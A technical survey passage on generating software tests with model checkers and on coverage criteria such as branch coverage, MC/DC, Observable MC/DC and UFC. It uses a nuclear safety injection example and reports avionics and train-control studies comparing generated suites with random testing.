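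Hamon and colleagues compared them on a model of a stopwatch with two buttons. The hardest goal is the transition that first increases the minutes counter, because the clock must tick 6,000 times before it can occur.

| Search | Length of the test | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit-state, depth-first | 24,001 steps | 25 seconds |
| Explicit-state, breadth-first | none found in reasonable time | |
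| Explicit-state, either order, buttons removed from the model | 6,001 steps | little more than a second |
| Symbolic | about 6,000 steps | 125 seconds to search, 50 to write out the test |

The depth-first test is four times as long as necessary because it contains many button presses between the ticks. The bounded checker has no row because Hamon and colleagues put its practical limit at about 30 to 50 steps, which is also too few for the 88-step safety injection run. With a bound of 50, the checker would find no counterexample to the trap property for leaving TooLow, and a tester who took this as proof would wrongly classify the branch as infeasible.

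No type of checker is best for every model. Hamon and colleagues report that Gargantini and Heitmeyer found the tests from depth-first search often too long to be useful and were satisfied with a symbolic checker. Heimdahl's group found that on large models a symbolic checker spent most of its time choosing an order for the variables in its diagrams. They preferred a bounded checker with a limit of about five steps, which was enough for their models. However, very short tests have generally been poor at finding faults.

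### Extending tests to reach several goals

The basic loop starts every search from the beginning. Hamon and colleagues instead make each test continue for as long as it can reach something new:

1. Run the checker on AG ¬(b₁ ∨ b₂ ∨ … ∨ bₙ), where b₁ to bₙ are all the goals still open. The counterexample leads to any one of them, usually an easy one.
2. Cross off every goal that the sequence covers, and remove the parts of the model that no longer affect the open goals.
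3. Search again from the last state of the sequence, and append the result.
4. When no extension turns up, save the test and begin a new one from a starting state.

Fewer tests save time in the laboratory because each new test may require engineers to reset the attached hardware. Searching separately for each state and transition that the stopwatch's buttons control produced 11 tests with 26 steps in total. Crossing off other goals that a test happened to cover reduced this to 8 tests and 20 steps. Extending a test to reach the remaining goals made a single test of 11 to 14 steps enough, and 11 is the minimum.

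Extension also makes distant goals easier to reach. If a goal lies 20 steps from the start, a bounded checker may find it through four or five searches of depth 5, each beginning where the last one ended, even when a single search of depth 20 would take too much computation. This works only if there are other goals along the way. The minutes counter has no intermediate goals for thousands of steps, so Hamon and colleagues start each new test with a symbolic search and use the bounded checker for the extensions. Step 2 removes the buttons from the model before they search for the counter's goals, and without that step, generating the tests takes five times as long. The final suite for the stopwatch has tests of 12, 101 and 6,001 steps. The longest makes the 101-step test unnecessary. Their method doesn't detect this, but a final check for redundant tests would.

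They also tried the method on two larger models. For the gear-shift logic of a four-speed automatic transmission, with 23 states and 25 transitions, it took a couple of minutes to produce one 73-step test that covers everything. For a flight guidance system with 576 state variables, the goal was to make each of 185 variables true at least once. One 44-step test did this for all but two, and a separate check proved that those two can never be true. The suite therefore has full coverage in the strict sense that no goal is left unresolved.

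### Tests from altered specifications

Ammann, Black and Majurski (1998), in *Using Model Checking to Generate Tests from Specifications*, use mutants of the specification instead of branch predicates. Each mutant is a copy of the specification with a small change, and the checker finds a run that exposes the change. This adapts mutation testing, in which a test suite for a program is adequate if it can tell the program apart from slightly altered copies. Testers who use mutation testing assume that tests that detect simple faults are likely to detect complex ones too, a hypothesis Black and colleagues call the coupling effect.

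Ammann and colleagues write the specification twice, once as a state machine and once as a list of temporal-logic constraints. The two versions agree, so the model checker can find a counterexample only after someone changes one of them. If the constraints are changed, the counterexample comes from the correct state machine, and a correct program must reproduce it. Changing the state machine instead produces a counterexample that contains wrong behaviour, so a correct program must depart from it.

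Tests that a program passes by departing from the mutant's behaviour are weaker evidence. A program with some other fault may also depart from it, and the tester would then count its wrong output as a success. Running the same inputs through the original specification would give the correct outputs to compare with.

Ammann and colleagues tried the method on a car's cruise control, specified by an SCR mode table. The checker produced 246 counterexamples from 275 mutants. Many were duplicates or the beginning of a longer test, and removing these left 71 tests. A correct program reproduces 11 of them and departs from the other 60. On a Java program of fewer than 100 lines, the tests covered 14 of the 16 branches. One missed branch was impossible to execute, and the other required a step on which the mode stays the same. Mode tables don't list this no-change case (M5 in the safety injection system),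 so the mutation rules had no entry to alter.

A long-standing problem with mutating programs is that some mutants behave exactly like the original. No algorithm can identify all of them, so people have to sort them out by hand. In a finite model, the checker identifies such mutants automatically, because it finds no counterexample for them.

Mutation can also produce the boundary tests that branch coverage leaves out. If a tester changes ≥ to > in the first row of the mode table, the counterexample has to include a pressure of exactly 900. Ammann and colleagues describe this kind of change for programs, but it wasn't one of the four changes they applied to the cruise control.

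### Results on 157 train-control programs

The largest trial of these techniques used the same search on program logic rather than requirement tables. In *Automated Test Generation using Model-Checking*, Enoiu, Čaušević and colleagues studied 157 programs from a train control system developed by Bombardier Transportation. Engineers had drawn the programs as diagrams of connected blocks, with an average of about seven blocks per program. The researchers' tool translates each diagram into a model for the checker UPPAAL and searches for tests that meet three criteria: decision coverage, which is another name for branch coverage; condition coverage, which requires every atomic condition to come out both true and false; and MC/DC, the strictest. The researchers stopped each search after 10 minutes, a limit they set after talking to the company's engineers about how long a tester would need.

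| | Search finished | Search stopped at 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 123 | 34 |
| Decisions per program | 1 to 22, average 5 | 12 to 196, average 38 |
| Decision coverage | 100% | 82% on average |
| Condition coverage | 100% | 88% on average |
| MC/DC | 100% | 65% on average |

When the search finished, the median time was 0.34 seconds for decision coverage and 0.51 seconds for MC/DC, and the slowest program took 134 seconds. Larger programs were much more likely to run out of time, but the number of decisions does not fully determine the outcome, since some programs with 12 to 22 decisions finished and others did not.

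For the 34 unfinished programs, Enoiu and colleagues cannot tell whether the missing goals are impossible or just need longer tests. The percentages in the last column are therefore lower bounds on the coverage of reachable goals. The company's certification process requires at least 80 percent decision coverage for every program, and although the average is 82 percent, some of the 34 programs may well fall below 80.

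UPPAAL's models contain clocks, so a wait of any length can be a single step, which helps with one problem that made the stopwatch difficult. One of the programs controls a ventilation compressor and has a 10-second timer. Its test for decision coverage needs only four steps, at 0, 0, 9 and 10 seconds.

An engineer has to enter the expected outputs by hand because the tool cannot generate them independently. Its model comes from the program under test and contains the same faults, so the model's outputs would always match the program's. Enoiu and colleagues showed how the engineer's check exposes a fault by removing a negation from the compressor program and generating tests from the faulty version. The program then failed to request a start when the compressor was enabled but not running, and an engineer comparing the output with the written requirement could see the error.

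## How many faults the suites find, and the stronger criteria

To find out whether covering every branch exposes faults, researchers plant known faults in a correct specification or program and count how many of the faulty versions a suite distinguishes from the original. In *Specification Test Coverage Adequacy Criteria = Specification Test Generation Inadequacy Criteria?* (2004), Heimdahl, George and Weber did this for suites that a model checker had generated from a specification. They found that random tests exposed more of the faults than those suites did.

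### The flight guidance experiment

The specification came from the avionics company Rockwell Collins and was close to a production model. It describes the mode logic of a flight guidance system, which compares an aircraft's position, speed and altitude with the desired values and issues pitch and roll commands. The mode logic decides which modes of operation are active. Each of its variables is either Boolean or takes one of a few named values, which suits a model checker.

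Heimdahl and colleagues read the model's revision history to learn what mistakes its developers had made. A program then seeded similar faults at random and produced 100 faulty specifications, 25 for each of four classes:

- Variable replacement: a reference to one variable becomes a reference to another of the same type.
- Condition insertion: a condition that a table ignored now has to be true.
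- Condition removal: the table now ignores a condition that used to matter.
- Condition negation: a condition that had to be true now has to be false, or the reverse.

They generated one suite for each of three criteria, with a separate test for each trap property. State coverage requires every state variable to take each of its possible values (246 trap properties). Transition coverage, the closest of the three to requirement-branch coverage, requires the guard of every transition to be true in one test and false in another (342). Decision coverage requires the same of every Boolean expression in the specification, including those inside named macros (424). They gave random testing the same effort, measured as the time needed to generate and run the tests.

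| Faults found | Random | State | Transition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable replacement | 21 | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| Condition insertion | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Condition removal | 15 | 4 | 11 | 8 |
| Condition negation | 25 | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| Total | 66 | 32 | 58 | 56 |

Nobody checked how many of the 100 seeded faults changed the specification's behaviour, so finding 66 of them can't be read as a detection rate of 66 percent. Some of the faults that every suite missed may not have changed the behaviour at all. The comparison between suites is still fair, because they all ran on the same faulty versions. With only one model and one set of faults, the gap between 66 and 58 is weak evidence that random testing is better, but state coverage clearly did badly.

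The generated tests were very short, averaging 1.000 steps for state coverage, 1.127 for transition coverage and 1.125 for decision coverage. Most variables in this model can move from any value to any other in a single step, and the bounded model checker always returns the shortest counterexample.

### Coverage without running the logic

Heimdahl and colleagues first suspected an error in their tool, but the suites provided the intended coverage. The researchers found two other causes.

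The first was a standby interface. The aircraft has two flight guidance systems, one for the pilot and one for the co-pilot. Usually only one is active, and the other copies its state so that it can take over. An active system enters its ROLL mode according to fairly complex rules, but an inactive one enters it as soon as the other side sends the command. Most of the tests therefore made the system inactive and commanded it into the required state. They never ran the mode logic, so they could not reveal faults in it.

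The safety injection system has no such shortcut, because only the pressure can move it into High. If engineers added a backup controller that copied the mode from the main one, the checker could refute "the mode is never High" in one step, and the resulting test would not involve the pressure.

Heimdahl and colleagues then restricted the model checker to cases where the system stays active, and regenerated the tests. State coverage now found 46 faults instead of 32, and transition coverage found 59 instead of 58. Both still found fewer than random testing, which found 66, and the tests were still barely longer than one step. The restriction also hides some faults. One seeded fault removed the condition "this side is active" from a rule, and no test can expose it if this side is always active. The tester also has to know about the interface to block it.

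The second cause was masking, in which a wrong intermediate value has no effect on any output that the test observes. Heimdahl and colleagues illustrate it with a fragment like this:

```
A := b or c
if (d and A) then ...
```

Two tests with c and d false, one with b true and one with b false, make A true in one test and false in the other, which satisfies decision coverage for the first line. But because d is false, the program takes the same path in both tests, so a mistake in the first line would go unnoticed. If A is a function instead of a variable, the program may not even call it. In the safety injection system, the modes Permitted and High mask tOverridden in the same way.

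### MC/DC on the override rule

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) addresses masking inside a single decision. A decision is a whole Boolean expression, and a condition is an atomic true-or-false statement within it. The tests must give each condition both values and show that each can by itself change the decision's outcome. Standards for the most critical airborne software require MC/DC, and researchers have since adapted it to neural networks.

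The branch O3, which clears the override, has four conditions:

mcPressure ≠ High ∧ (mcPressure′ = High ∨ (mReset = Off ∧ mReset′ = On))

Branch coverage requires only one step that makes this predicate true. MC/DC requires at least these five:

| Step | Old mode not High | New mode High | Reset was Off | Reset now On | O3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Pressure rises from 990 to 1,000, Reset stays Off | true | true | true | false | true |
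| B. In TooLow, Reset turns On | true | false | true | true | true |
| C. In High, pressure changes from 1,010 to 1,020, Reset stays Off | false | true | true | false | false |
| D. In TooLow, pressure changes, Reset stays On | true | false | false | true | false |
| E. In TooLow, pressure changes, Reset stays Off | true | false | true | false | false |

Steps A and C differ only in the first condition and have different outcomes, so they show its effect. A and E do the same for the second condition, B and D for the third, and B and E for the fourth. Rayadurgam and Heimdahl note in *Generating MC/DC Adequate Test Sequences Through Model Checking* that a decision with N conditions can need as few as N + 1 tests, because a test can belong to several pairs.

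The pairs are difficult to generate with a model checker because a trap property describes one run and each pair needs two. Rayadurgam and Heimdahl solve this by adding a transition that resets the model to its starting state, and a few variables that carry the truth values of the conditions across the reset. One counterexample then contains both tests, and a tool splits it in two. In trials on six versions of a flight guidance model, the bounded checker took 17.2 seconds on the second largest and 45.4 seconds on the largest. A symbolic checker took 4,760 seconds on the second largest and did not finish the largest.

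A slightly looser form, masking MC/DC, avoids the pairs. The other conditions may differ between the two tests as long as they do not hide the one of interest. Each requirement is then a single predicate. For "Reset was Off", the two predicates are:

- mcPressure ≠ High ∧ mcPressure′ ≠ High ∧ mReset = Off ∧ mReset′ = On
- mcPressure ≠ High ∧ mcPressure′ ≠ High ∧ mReset = On ∧ mReset′ = On

Neither form requires a block to be in force. A tester could take all five steps in the table with Block off throughout, which keeps tOverridden false, and a program that ignored both switches would pass. MC/DC shows that a condition can change its decision, but the decision may still not affect the output. Gay, Rajan and colleagues point out in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* that programmers can also weaken the criterion by restructuring the code.

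### Criteria for temporal-logic requirements

Many requirements are single sentences, not tables, and engineers can write them in linear temporal logic. In this logic, G p means that p holds at every step of a run, F p that it holds at some step, X p that it holds at the next step, and p U q that p holds until q does. For the safety injection system, one such requirement is:

G((mWaterPres < 900 ∧ mReset = On) → cSafetyInjection = On)

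It follows from the tables if the system starts at pressure 14 with no block and the pressure moves in small steps, because Reset clears any block and prevents a new one.

Whalen, Rajan and colleagues (2006), in *Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing*, define three criteria for requirements of this kind, from weakest to strongest.

Requirements coverage needs one test in which the requirement holds. A test that leaves Reset off throughout is enough, even though the requirement's "if" part never becomes true. Antecedent coverage also needs the "if" part to become true, so some test must have Reset on at low pressure.

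Unique First Cause coverage, or UFC, applies the idea of MC/DC to whole runs. Each atomic condition must at some point be the one that makes the requirement true. The example has three conditions, so a suite must reach three kinds of state:

| Condition that decides | Predicate |
|---|---|
| Pressure | mWaterPres ≥ 900 ∧ mReset = On ∧ cSafetyInjection = Off |
| Reset | mWaterPres < 900 ∧ mReset = Off ∧ cSafetyInjection = Off |
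| Injection | mWaterPres < 900 ∧ mReset = On ∧ cSafetyInjection = On |

The second predicate requires a test to activate a block, because injection is otherwise on at low pressure. If A is the requirement without its G and a is one of these predicates, the complete formula for the test is A U (a ∧ G A), which means that the requirement holds up to the state where the chosen condition determines the result, and afterwards. The word "First" in the name matters for properties such as F(a ∨ b). If a becomes true at step 2 and b at step 5, the test counts only for a.

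Whalen and colleagues generated all three suites for a flight guidance system with 293 requirements and measured how much of the model's logic each suite covered.

| | Requirements coverage | Antecedent coverage | UFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap properties | 293 | 293 | 887 |
| Tests | 293 | 293 | 715 |
| Generation time | 3 min | 14 min | 35 min |
| Transition coverage of the model | 32% | 90% | 99% |
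| MC/DC of the model | 0.3% | 24% | 54% |

The checker proved the other 172 UFC trap properties, which means that in each case the condition never affects whether its requirement holds. Many had harmless explanations in the design, but others revealed weaknesses in the requirements that the team had not known about.

The UFC suite reached only 54 percent MC/DC partly because many requirements refer to a macro by name. One such macro combines six conditions, but UFC treats it as a single condition. When Whalen and colleagues added the macro's definition as a requirement, UFC produced 13 more tests.

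### Carrying a fault to an output

UFC refers to outputs only where the requirement does, but other methods directly require a fault to reach an output. Okun, Black and Yesha, in *Testing with Model Checker*, start from the mutation method, in which the model checker finds a run that exposes a small change to the specification. Their example computes an intermediate value a = e × d + b and sets the output to High if a is greater than 10 and to Low otherwise. A mutant uses d + 1 in place of d. The mutation method returned a test with e = 1, d = 0 and b = 0, where a is 0 in the original and 1 in the mutant. The output is Low in both, so a tester who sees only outputs can't detect the change.

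To avoid this, Okun and colleagues place the original and the mutant side by side in one model, give them the same inputs and ask the checker to prove

AG(original output = mutant output)

Every counterexample now makes the original and the mutant produce different outputs. For the same mutant, the checker chose b = 10, which makes a equal to 10 in the original and 11 in the mutant, so the outputs differ.

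Likewise, a mutant of the safety injection system that accepts a block only in TooLow would produce a test that continues until the pressure falls below 900. The test for O2, by contrast, ends as soon as someone turns Block on.

Okun and colleagues tested the method on 39 faulty versions of a 135-line program from an aircraft collision avoidance system. The older method produced 83 tests and found 59 percent of the faults. The side-by-side method found all of them with 52 tests. A third method, which replaces every intermediate variable with its definition until only inputs and outputs remain, also found all of them but used 139 tests. Its formulas can grow exponentially, while the side-by-side method enlarges the model's state space. The program was small, so the experiment is weak evidence of how either method would perform on a large specification.

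Whalen, Gay and colleagues, in *Observable Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, build the same demand into MC/DC. They call an expression observable in a test if replacing its value, and nothing else, would change the output. With P(t) for the output of program P on test t, Observable MC/DC requires two things for every condition c:

- a test t for which P(t) ≠ P[c replaced by true](t)
- a test t for which P(t) ≠ P[c replaced by false](t)

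The criterion produces eight requirements for O3, two for each condition. One short test can meet five of them. It starts at a pressure of 14 with both switches off, turns Block on, lets the pressure rise to 24, and turns Reset on. Injection should be on, off, off and on at these four steps. Forcing "new mode High" or "Reset now On" to true at the pressure change ends the block early, and injection comes on. Forcing "old mode not High", "Reset was Off" or "Reset now On" to false at the last step keeps the block in place, and injection stays off.

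No test can meet the other three requirements. Forcing "old mode not High" or "Reset was Off" to true can only trigger a clear when no block exists, so it changes nothing. Forcing "new mode High" to false lets a block survive into High, but the table's separate entry for leaving High removes it before it can affect injection. A suite can satisfy ordinary MC/DC for all four conditions without revealing that these three requirements can't be met.

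Checking the definition directly would require running two versions of the program for every condition. Whalen and colleagues instead attach a tag to each condition and follow it through the computation. A tag disappears when another value masks it, and the condition counts as observed if its tag reaches an output. The method also follows tags through stored values, so it can require a test to continue until a delayed effect appears. It sometimes counts a condition as observed when the condition has no influence on the output. For example, if a program sets its output to 0 whether c is true or false, the tag of c still reaches the output.

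### Comparisons with random suites of equal size

A stronger criterion usually requires more tests, and a larger suite finds more faults because of its size alone, so a fair comparison needs random suites of the same size. Staats, Whalen and colleagues made this comparison for the three requirements criteria in *Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing*, a follow-up to the 2006 work. They used two parts of a cockpit display manager (DWM 1 and 2) and the lateral and vertical mode logic of a flight guidance system (Latctl and Vertmax). For each system they created 600 faulty versions and 25 suites per criterion, and matched each suite with a random one that had about the same total number of steps. Each pair below gives the average share of faults found by the criterion's suites, then by the random suites.

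| Criterion | DWM 1 | DWM 2 | Latctl | Vertmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements coverage | 77.8% / 78.7% | 0.0% / 1.6% | 17.1% / 49.8% | 22.4% / 26.6% |
| Antecedent coverage | 78.6% / 78.7% | 0.0% / 1.3% | 59.0% / 62.1% | 46.9% / 42.5% |
| UFC | 88.0% / 81.6% | 5.4% / 9.4% | 85.2% / 82.7% | 81.5% / 72.2% |

UFC beat random testing on three of the four systems, but the two weaker criteria generally did not. Staats and colleagues write that random suites always outperformed the weaker criteria, although antecedent coverage is slightly ahead on Vertmax in their own averages. On DWM 2, the complexity of the requirements was inside arithmetic expressions, so the tests generated for UFC were all simple. The tests generated for requirements coverage on that system were all identical.

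Random tests do well partly because model checkers are built to return counterexamples that people can understand. *Assessing Testing Evidence* (Software Engineering Center, 2015) gives an example of each kind of test. The model checker's test changes one of five inputs once, while the random test gives the inputs new values at almost every step. Staats and colleagues observe that a minimal test may do almost nothing, whereas a random one at least does something.

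This advantage depends on the system. Their random tests had 2 to 10 steps, which is enough for mode logic that can change state in one step. But if pressure in the safety injection system starts at 14 and changes by at most 10 per step, it cannot exceed 114 in 10 steps. Random tests of that length would never get the system out of TooLow, and a model checker used to find a path to High would have a clear advantage.

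*The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (Gay, Staats and colleagues) extended the comparison to code coverage on seven systems: the same four avionics systems, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking, and two parts of a medical infusion pump. On the avionics systems, suites generated for condition coverage, decision coverage or MC/DC found up to 40.6 percent fewer faults than random suites of equal size. On the other three, they matched or beat random testing. Observable MC/DC was generally at least as good as random testing on all seven. The two pump systems also had real faults from development, and on those faults the generated suites did up to 93.4 percent worse.

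They also generated tests at random and kept a subset that achieved the coverage. For most combinations of system and criterion, these suites sometimes found up to 13.1 percent more faults than purely random suites of the same size. Coverage therefore seems to work better as a check on tests produced by other means than as the only goal of generation. Fraser and Gargantini (2009), in *An Evaluation of Specification Based Test Generation Techniques using Model Checkers*, got their best results by combining different kinds of criteria. They kept the combined suite relatively small by generating tests only for goals that earlier tests had missed.

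### Which variables the oracle checks

All these results depend on what the oracle compares. An oracle that checks every internal variable sees a wrong intermediate value immediately, so masking after a decision no longer matters. On four avionics systems and a microwave controller, Whalen and colleagues compared Observable MC/DC with ordinary MC/DC under both kinds of oracle:

| Oracle | Additional faults found with Observable MC/DC |
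|---|---|
| Outputs only | 2% to 88% |
| All internal variables and outputs | 1% to 14%, median 4.5% |

The stronger criterion helps most when the tester can see only outputs. However, in pilot studies for the requirements criteria, Staats and colleagues got similar results whether or not the oracle included internal variables.

Checking every variable often takes too much effort, and for some controllers it is impossible. A neural network, for instance, has no variable called tOverridden, so its tester has to rely on outputs.

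### Covered branches that no test checks

Recent work measures the same problem in ordinary software. Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026), in *Covered Is Not Checked*, take each branch outcome that a test suite covers, force the program to go the other way, and rerun the tests that reached it. An outcome counts as checked if a test that used to pass now fails because of the change. On eleven open-source Java projects, the developers' own tests covered 32,944 branch outcomes:

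| Result of forcing the opposite outcome | Share of covered outcomes |
|---|---|
| A test fails | 79.8% |
| The program takes a different path but every test passes | 18.2% |
| Unresolved, for example because the program never finishes | 2.0% |

Even among the 2,609 methods whose tests covered every outcome, a third had at least one outcome that the tests did not check.

An outcome can go unchecked for reasons other than a weak oracle. Rahman and colleagues examined 22 unchecked outcomes by hand. Eleven needed a different input, because both outcomes gave the same result on the inputs the tests used. Only two produced a visible difference that the tests failed to check. One was an artefact of the measurement. In the other eight, the change did not affect any result that mattered, and the safety injection table's redundant entry for leaving High would be another such case.

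An earlier method counts an outcome as checked if a test examines a value that depends on it, but the experiment shows that tests can still miss a change in such an outcome. Among the outcomes that both methods could assess, 19 percent of those the earlier method counted as checked could change without any test failing.

Rahman and colleagues then switched off the tests' assertions, which compare results with expected values, but had the tests run the same code. Coverage stayed the same, but on every project the tests found fewer of the seeded faults that do not alter branch conditions. For a command-line library, the share found fell from 90.6 to 48.6 percent. The weakened tests detected the faults they still found mainly because the program crashed. A controller that leaves injection off at low pressure does not crash, so only a comparison with the expected output would reveal that fault.

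## How program structure changes what the same tests cover

MC/DC and branch coverage of code depend on how a programmer writes a decision, so two programs with identical behaviour can get different coverage from the same tests. Differences in structure between a specification and its implementation already cause problems in ordinary code.

### One rule written two ways

In the safety injection system, a block takes effect if the operator turns Block on in TooLow or Permitted while Reset is off. A programmer might use an intermediate variable for the modes:

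```
can_block = too_low or permitted
set_block = can_block and block_request
```

Here `too_low` and `permitted` refer to the old mode, and `block_request` is true on a step where Block turns On with Reset off. Another programmer might write the same rule as one expression, with the intermediate variable inlined:

```
set_block = (too_low or permitted) and block_request
```

Suppose a tester runs this sequence, starting at pressure 14 with both switches off:

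| Step | too_low | permitted | block_request | can_block | set_block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Block turns On | true | false | true | true | true |
| 2. Pressure rises to 920 | true | false | false | true | false |
| 3. Pressure rises to 1,010 | false | true | false | true | false |
| 4. Block turns Off | false | false | false | false | false |
| 5. Block turns On | false | false | true | false | false |

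The sequence satisfies MC/DC on the two-line program. In the first line, steps 2 and 4 show the effect of `too_low`, and steps 3 and 4 show the effect of `permitted`. In the second line, steps 1 and 5 show the effect of `can_block`, and steps 1 and 2 show the effect of `block_request`.

In the one-line program, the same sequence never shows that `permitted` affects `set_block`. `permitted` is true only at step 3, where `block_request` is false, so `set_block` would be false in any mode. If the programmer had left out `permitted`, so that the system accepted a block only in TooLow, the program would still pass all five steps. MC/DC on the one-line program requires the tester to add a step that turns Block on in Permitted, but the mistake stays masked until the pressure falls below 900.

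Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl (2008), in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on MC/DC Test Adequacy Coverage*, use an expression of the same shape, `(in_1 or in_2) and in_3`. They give four tests that satisfy MC/DC when an intermediate variable holds the OR. If the programmer wrote "or" where "and" was correct, those tests cannot detect the error, but any set that satisfies MC/DC on the whole expression, written without that variable, would.

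Programmers have good reasons to use intermediate variables, such as making code readable and not computing a value twice. They may also use them because simple decisions make MC/DC easier to reach. People building Simulink models rarely face this choice, because tools measure MC/DC separately for each logical block, as in the two-line program.

### Coverage losses on avionics models

Rajan and colleagues measured the effect on six avionics systems and two toy examples. They generated two equivalent programs from each Simulink model, a split one with many intermediate variables and an inlined one with most of them removed. A model checker produced tests that reached all achievable MC/DC on the split program. The researchers removed redundant tests and ran the rest on the inlined program. Some MC/DC requirements are impossible to meet, so the table gives coverage as a share of what is achievable.

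| System | Tests needed for split program | MC/DC of inlined program with these tests | Tests needed for inlined program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, ToyFGS 05 | 75 | 80.2% | 166 |
| Flight guidance, Latctl | 52 | 88.3% | 77 |
| Flight guidance, Vertmax | 235 | 86.3% | 285 |
| Display manager, DWM 1 | 18 | 87.9% | 29 |
| Display manager, DWM 2 | 39 | 66.9% | 88 |
| Display manager, DWM 3 | 23 | 13.6% | 463 |
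| Wheel brakes (toy) | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Sensor voting (toy) | 10 | 98.6% | 12 |

The six avionics systems lost 29.5 percentage points of coverage on average. Without DWM 3, the average loss would be about 18 points. DWM 3 consists almost entirely of complex Boolean mode logic, so inlining turned many small decisions into a few large ones. Latctl has less of this logic and lost the least of the six. The toy examples lost almost nothing because their decisions are simple, and Rajan and colleagues warn that experiments on such examples can mislead.

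Inlining also exposed conditions that have no effect. On the split version of ToyFGS 05, tests could meet 91.2 percent of the MC/DC requirements, but on the inlined version only 41.9 percent. The model was a literal translation of an earlier one that expressed its conditions as tables. Formulas from such tables tend to be large and redundant, so many of their conditions can never change the result. Rajan and colleagues call them essentially dead code. Most of them still count as tested when coverage is measured on the split program.

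### Effects on fault finding

Lower coverage would matter little if the tests still found the faults. In their 2016 study of program structure, Gay and colleagues planted faults in split and inlined versions of four avionics systems, and used a model checker to discard every fault that could not affect an output. The table compares two kinds of suite on the inlined programs. "Split suites" reach full achievable MC/DC on the split program, and "inlined suites" do so on the inlined one. All values are medians over 100 suites, with an oracle that checks only outputs. (The names DWM 1 and DWM 2 do not seem to refer to the same models as in 2008, since the results for DWM 1 are completely different.)

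| | DWM 1 | DWM 2 | Vertmax | Latctl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in split suite | 27 | 69 | 68 | 28 |
| Tests in inlined suite | 450 | 250 | 334 | 63 |
| MC/DC reached by split suite | 13.1% | 53.3% | 32.0% | 67.7% |
| Faults found by split suite | 0.8% | 72.9% | 29.4% | 48.6% |
| Faults found by inlined suite | 67.8% | 88.8% | 85.6% | 74.9% |

The split suites for DWM 1 did little better on the program they came from, where they found 1.5 percent of the faults despite full achievable MC/DC.

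Because the inlined suites are larger, Gay and colleagues also cut them down to the size of the split suites. The reduced suites still reached between 84 and 97 percent of the achievable MC/DC on the inlined programs. On the split programs, the reduced suites found 25 percent of the faults in DWM 1, compared with 1.5 percent for the split suites, and 74 percent in Vertmax, compared with 51 percent. For DWM 2 the difference was only about three percentage points. Size explains part of the advantage, but the tests are also better, because a large decision requires specific combinations of inputs that also exercise other parts of the program.

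Coverage carried over much better in the other direction. Test suites for the inlined versions reached full achievable MC/DC on the split versions of three systems and 99.3 percent on Latctl, where they missed two requirements. One involved a condition that cannot affect the result, and the other involved an expression that the inlining tool had removed because it was always false.

The results change if the oracle checks every internal variable. When each suite ran on its own version of the program, the split suites found slightly more faults than the inlined suites on all four systems. The split version of DWM 1 has 576 variables to check and the inlined version has 28, so a wrong intermediate value is much easier to see in the split version. When both oracles checked only the variables the two versions share, the inlined suites again found more faults.

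Gay and colleagues recommend measuring MC/DC on an inlined version even if the delivered program is split. Splitting the program makes testing cheaper, so companies have an incentive to do it, and the coverage report would still show 100 percent. Whalen and colleagues developed a different solution, Observable MC/DC, after finding this dependence on structure. In the two-line program above, Observable MC/DC requires a test in which forcing `permitted` to false changes the output, so the tester has to turn Block on in Permitted and let the pressure fall, even though the program has an intermediate variable.

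### What tests from requirements leave uncovered

The way a programmer splits decisions doesn't change tests derived from requirements, but it does change how much of the program those tests cover. In the flight guidance experiment with 293 requirements, even the strongest requirements criterion, UFC, gave only 54 percent MC/DC of the model. Whalen and colleagues give three possible reasons a suite might cover the requirements well but the model badly: the model does things that no requirement specifies, some requirements are missing, or the criterion is too weak. They don't expect full coverage even from good requirements, because a designer always adds details.

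In *Assessing Requirements Quality Through Requirements Coverage*, Rajan, Heimdahl and Woodham looked for the reasons in five avionics systems. On three of them, UFC suites came within 10 to 20 percent of the achievable MC/DC. This gap is unsurprising, since the requirements were less detailed than the models. Coverage was very poor on the other two. One lacked many requirements. The other had good requirements, but their wording hid complex conditions behind simple names, so UFC required too few tests. Intermediate variables in a program can hide conditions from a coverage criterion in the same way.

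They also ran the comparison in reverse, generating tests for MC/DC on the model and measuring UFC on the requirements. On four systems, the tests came close to the achievable UFC coverage. On the fifth, the tests reached only 30 percent of the achievable coverage, and the researchers could not determine whether the model lacked required behaviour or MC/DC was too weak.

Handwritten tests can leave larger gaps. In *Are We There Yet?*, Murugesan, Whalen and colleagues wrote 16 tests for the alarm software of a medical infusion pump, using its 18 safety requirements as a reference. The tests executed 43.7 percent of the program's statements. They also met only 65.7 percent of the requirements' MC/DC obligations, so much of the uncovered code may have just needed more tests. A model checker generated 106 tests for MC/DC, and these executed 95 percent of the statements and met 85 percent of the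 requirements' obligations.

Even code that the tests execute may not be checked by any requirement. Murugesan and colleagues trace each requirement back through a test run to find the statements that could have influenced whether it held. In the pump's software, for instance, one statement records that the user has disabled the alarm sound. The requirement in their example does not depend on that record, so a test of that requirement would pass even if the statement were wrong. Statements that were executed but not checked by any requirement ranged from 2.4 percent of all statements in a microwave controller to 41.5 percent in a spacecraft docking system. The docking system had only three written requirements, and more than half of the statements its tests executed were unchecked.

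Murugesan and colleagues suggest reading the two measurements together:

| Coverage of the requirements | Code that a requirement checks | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The model lacks some required function |
| Low | Low | Tests, requirements or both are missing |
| High | Low | Requirements are missing |

### Why aviation practice combines the two

Developers of critical aircraft software follow the standard DO-178C or, in the studies above, its predecessor DO-178B. Under both versions, they write tests based on the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests execute. The required measurement depends on how dangerous a failure would be, and at the most critical level it is MC/DC. The coverage figure checks the requirements and their tests, so generating extra tests from the code just to raise it would defeat the purpose.

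Heimdahl, Whalen and Miller (2005), in *Requirements-Based Testing in a Model-Based World*, describe what developers can do about code that the tests did not reach:

- If a requirement covers the code, they write more tests for that requirement.
- If the code does something desirable that no requirement mentions, they extend the requirements.
- If the code is valid but deactivated, they establish that this is the case.
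- If the code serves no purpose, they remove it.

The safety injection system shows why neither half is enough. Suppose a program contains these lines:

```
if pressure == 437:
    injection = Off
```

A suite can reach all 12 branches of the tables without setting the pressure to 437. Coverage would show that no test executed the assignment. An engineer who looked for the requirement behind it would find none and could remove the lines.

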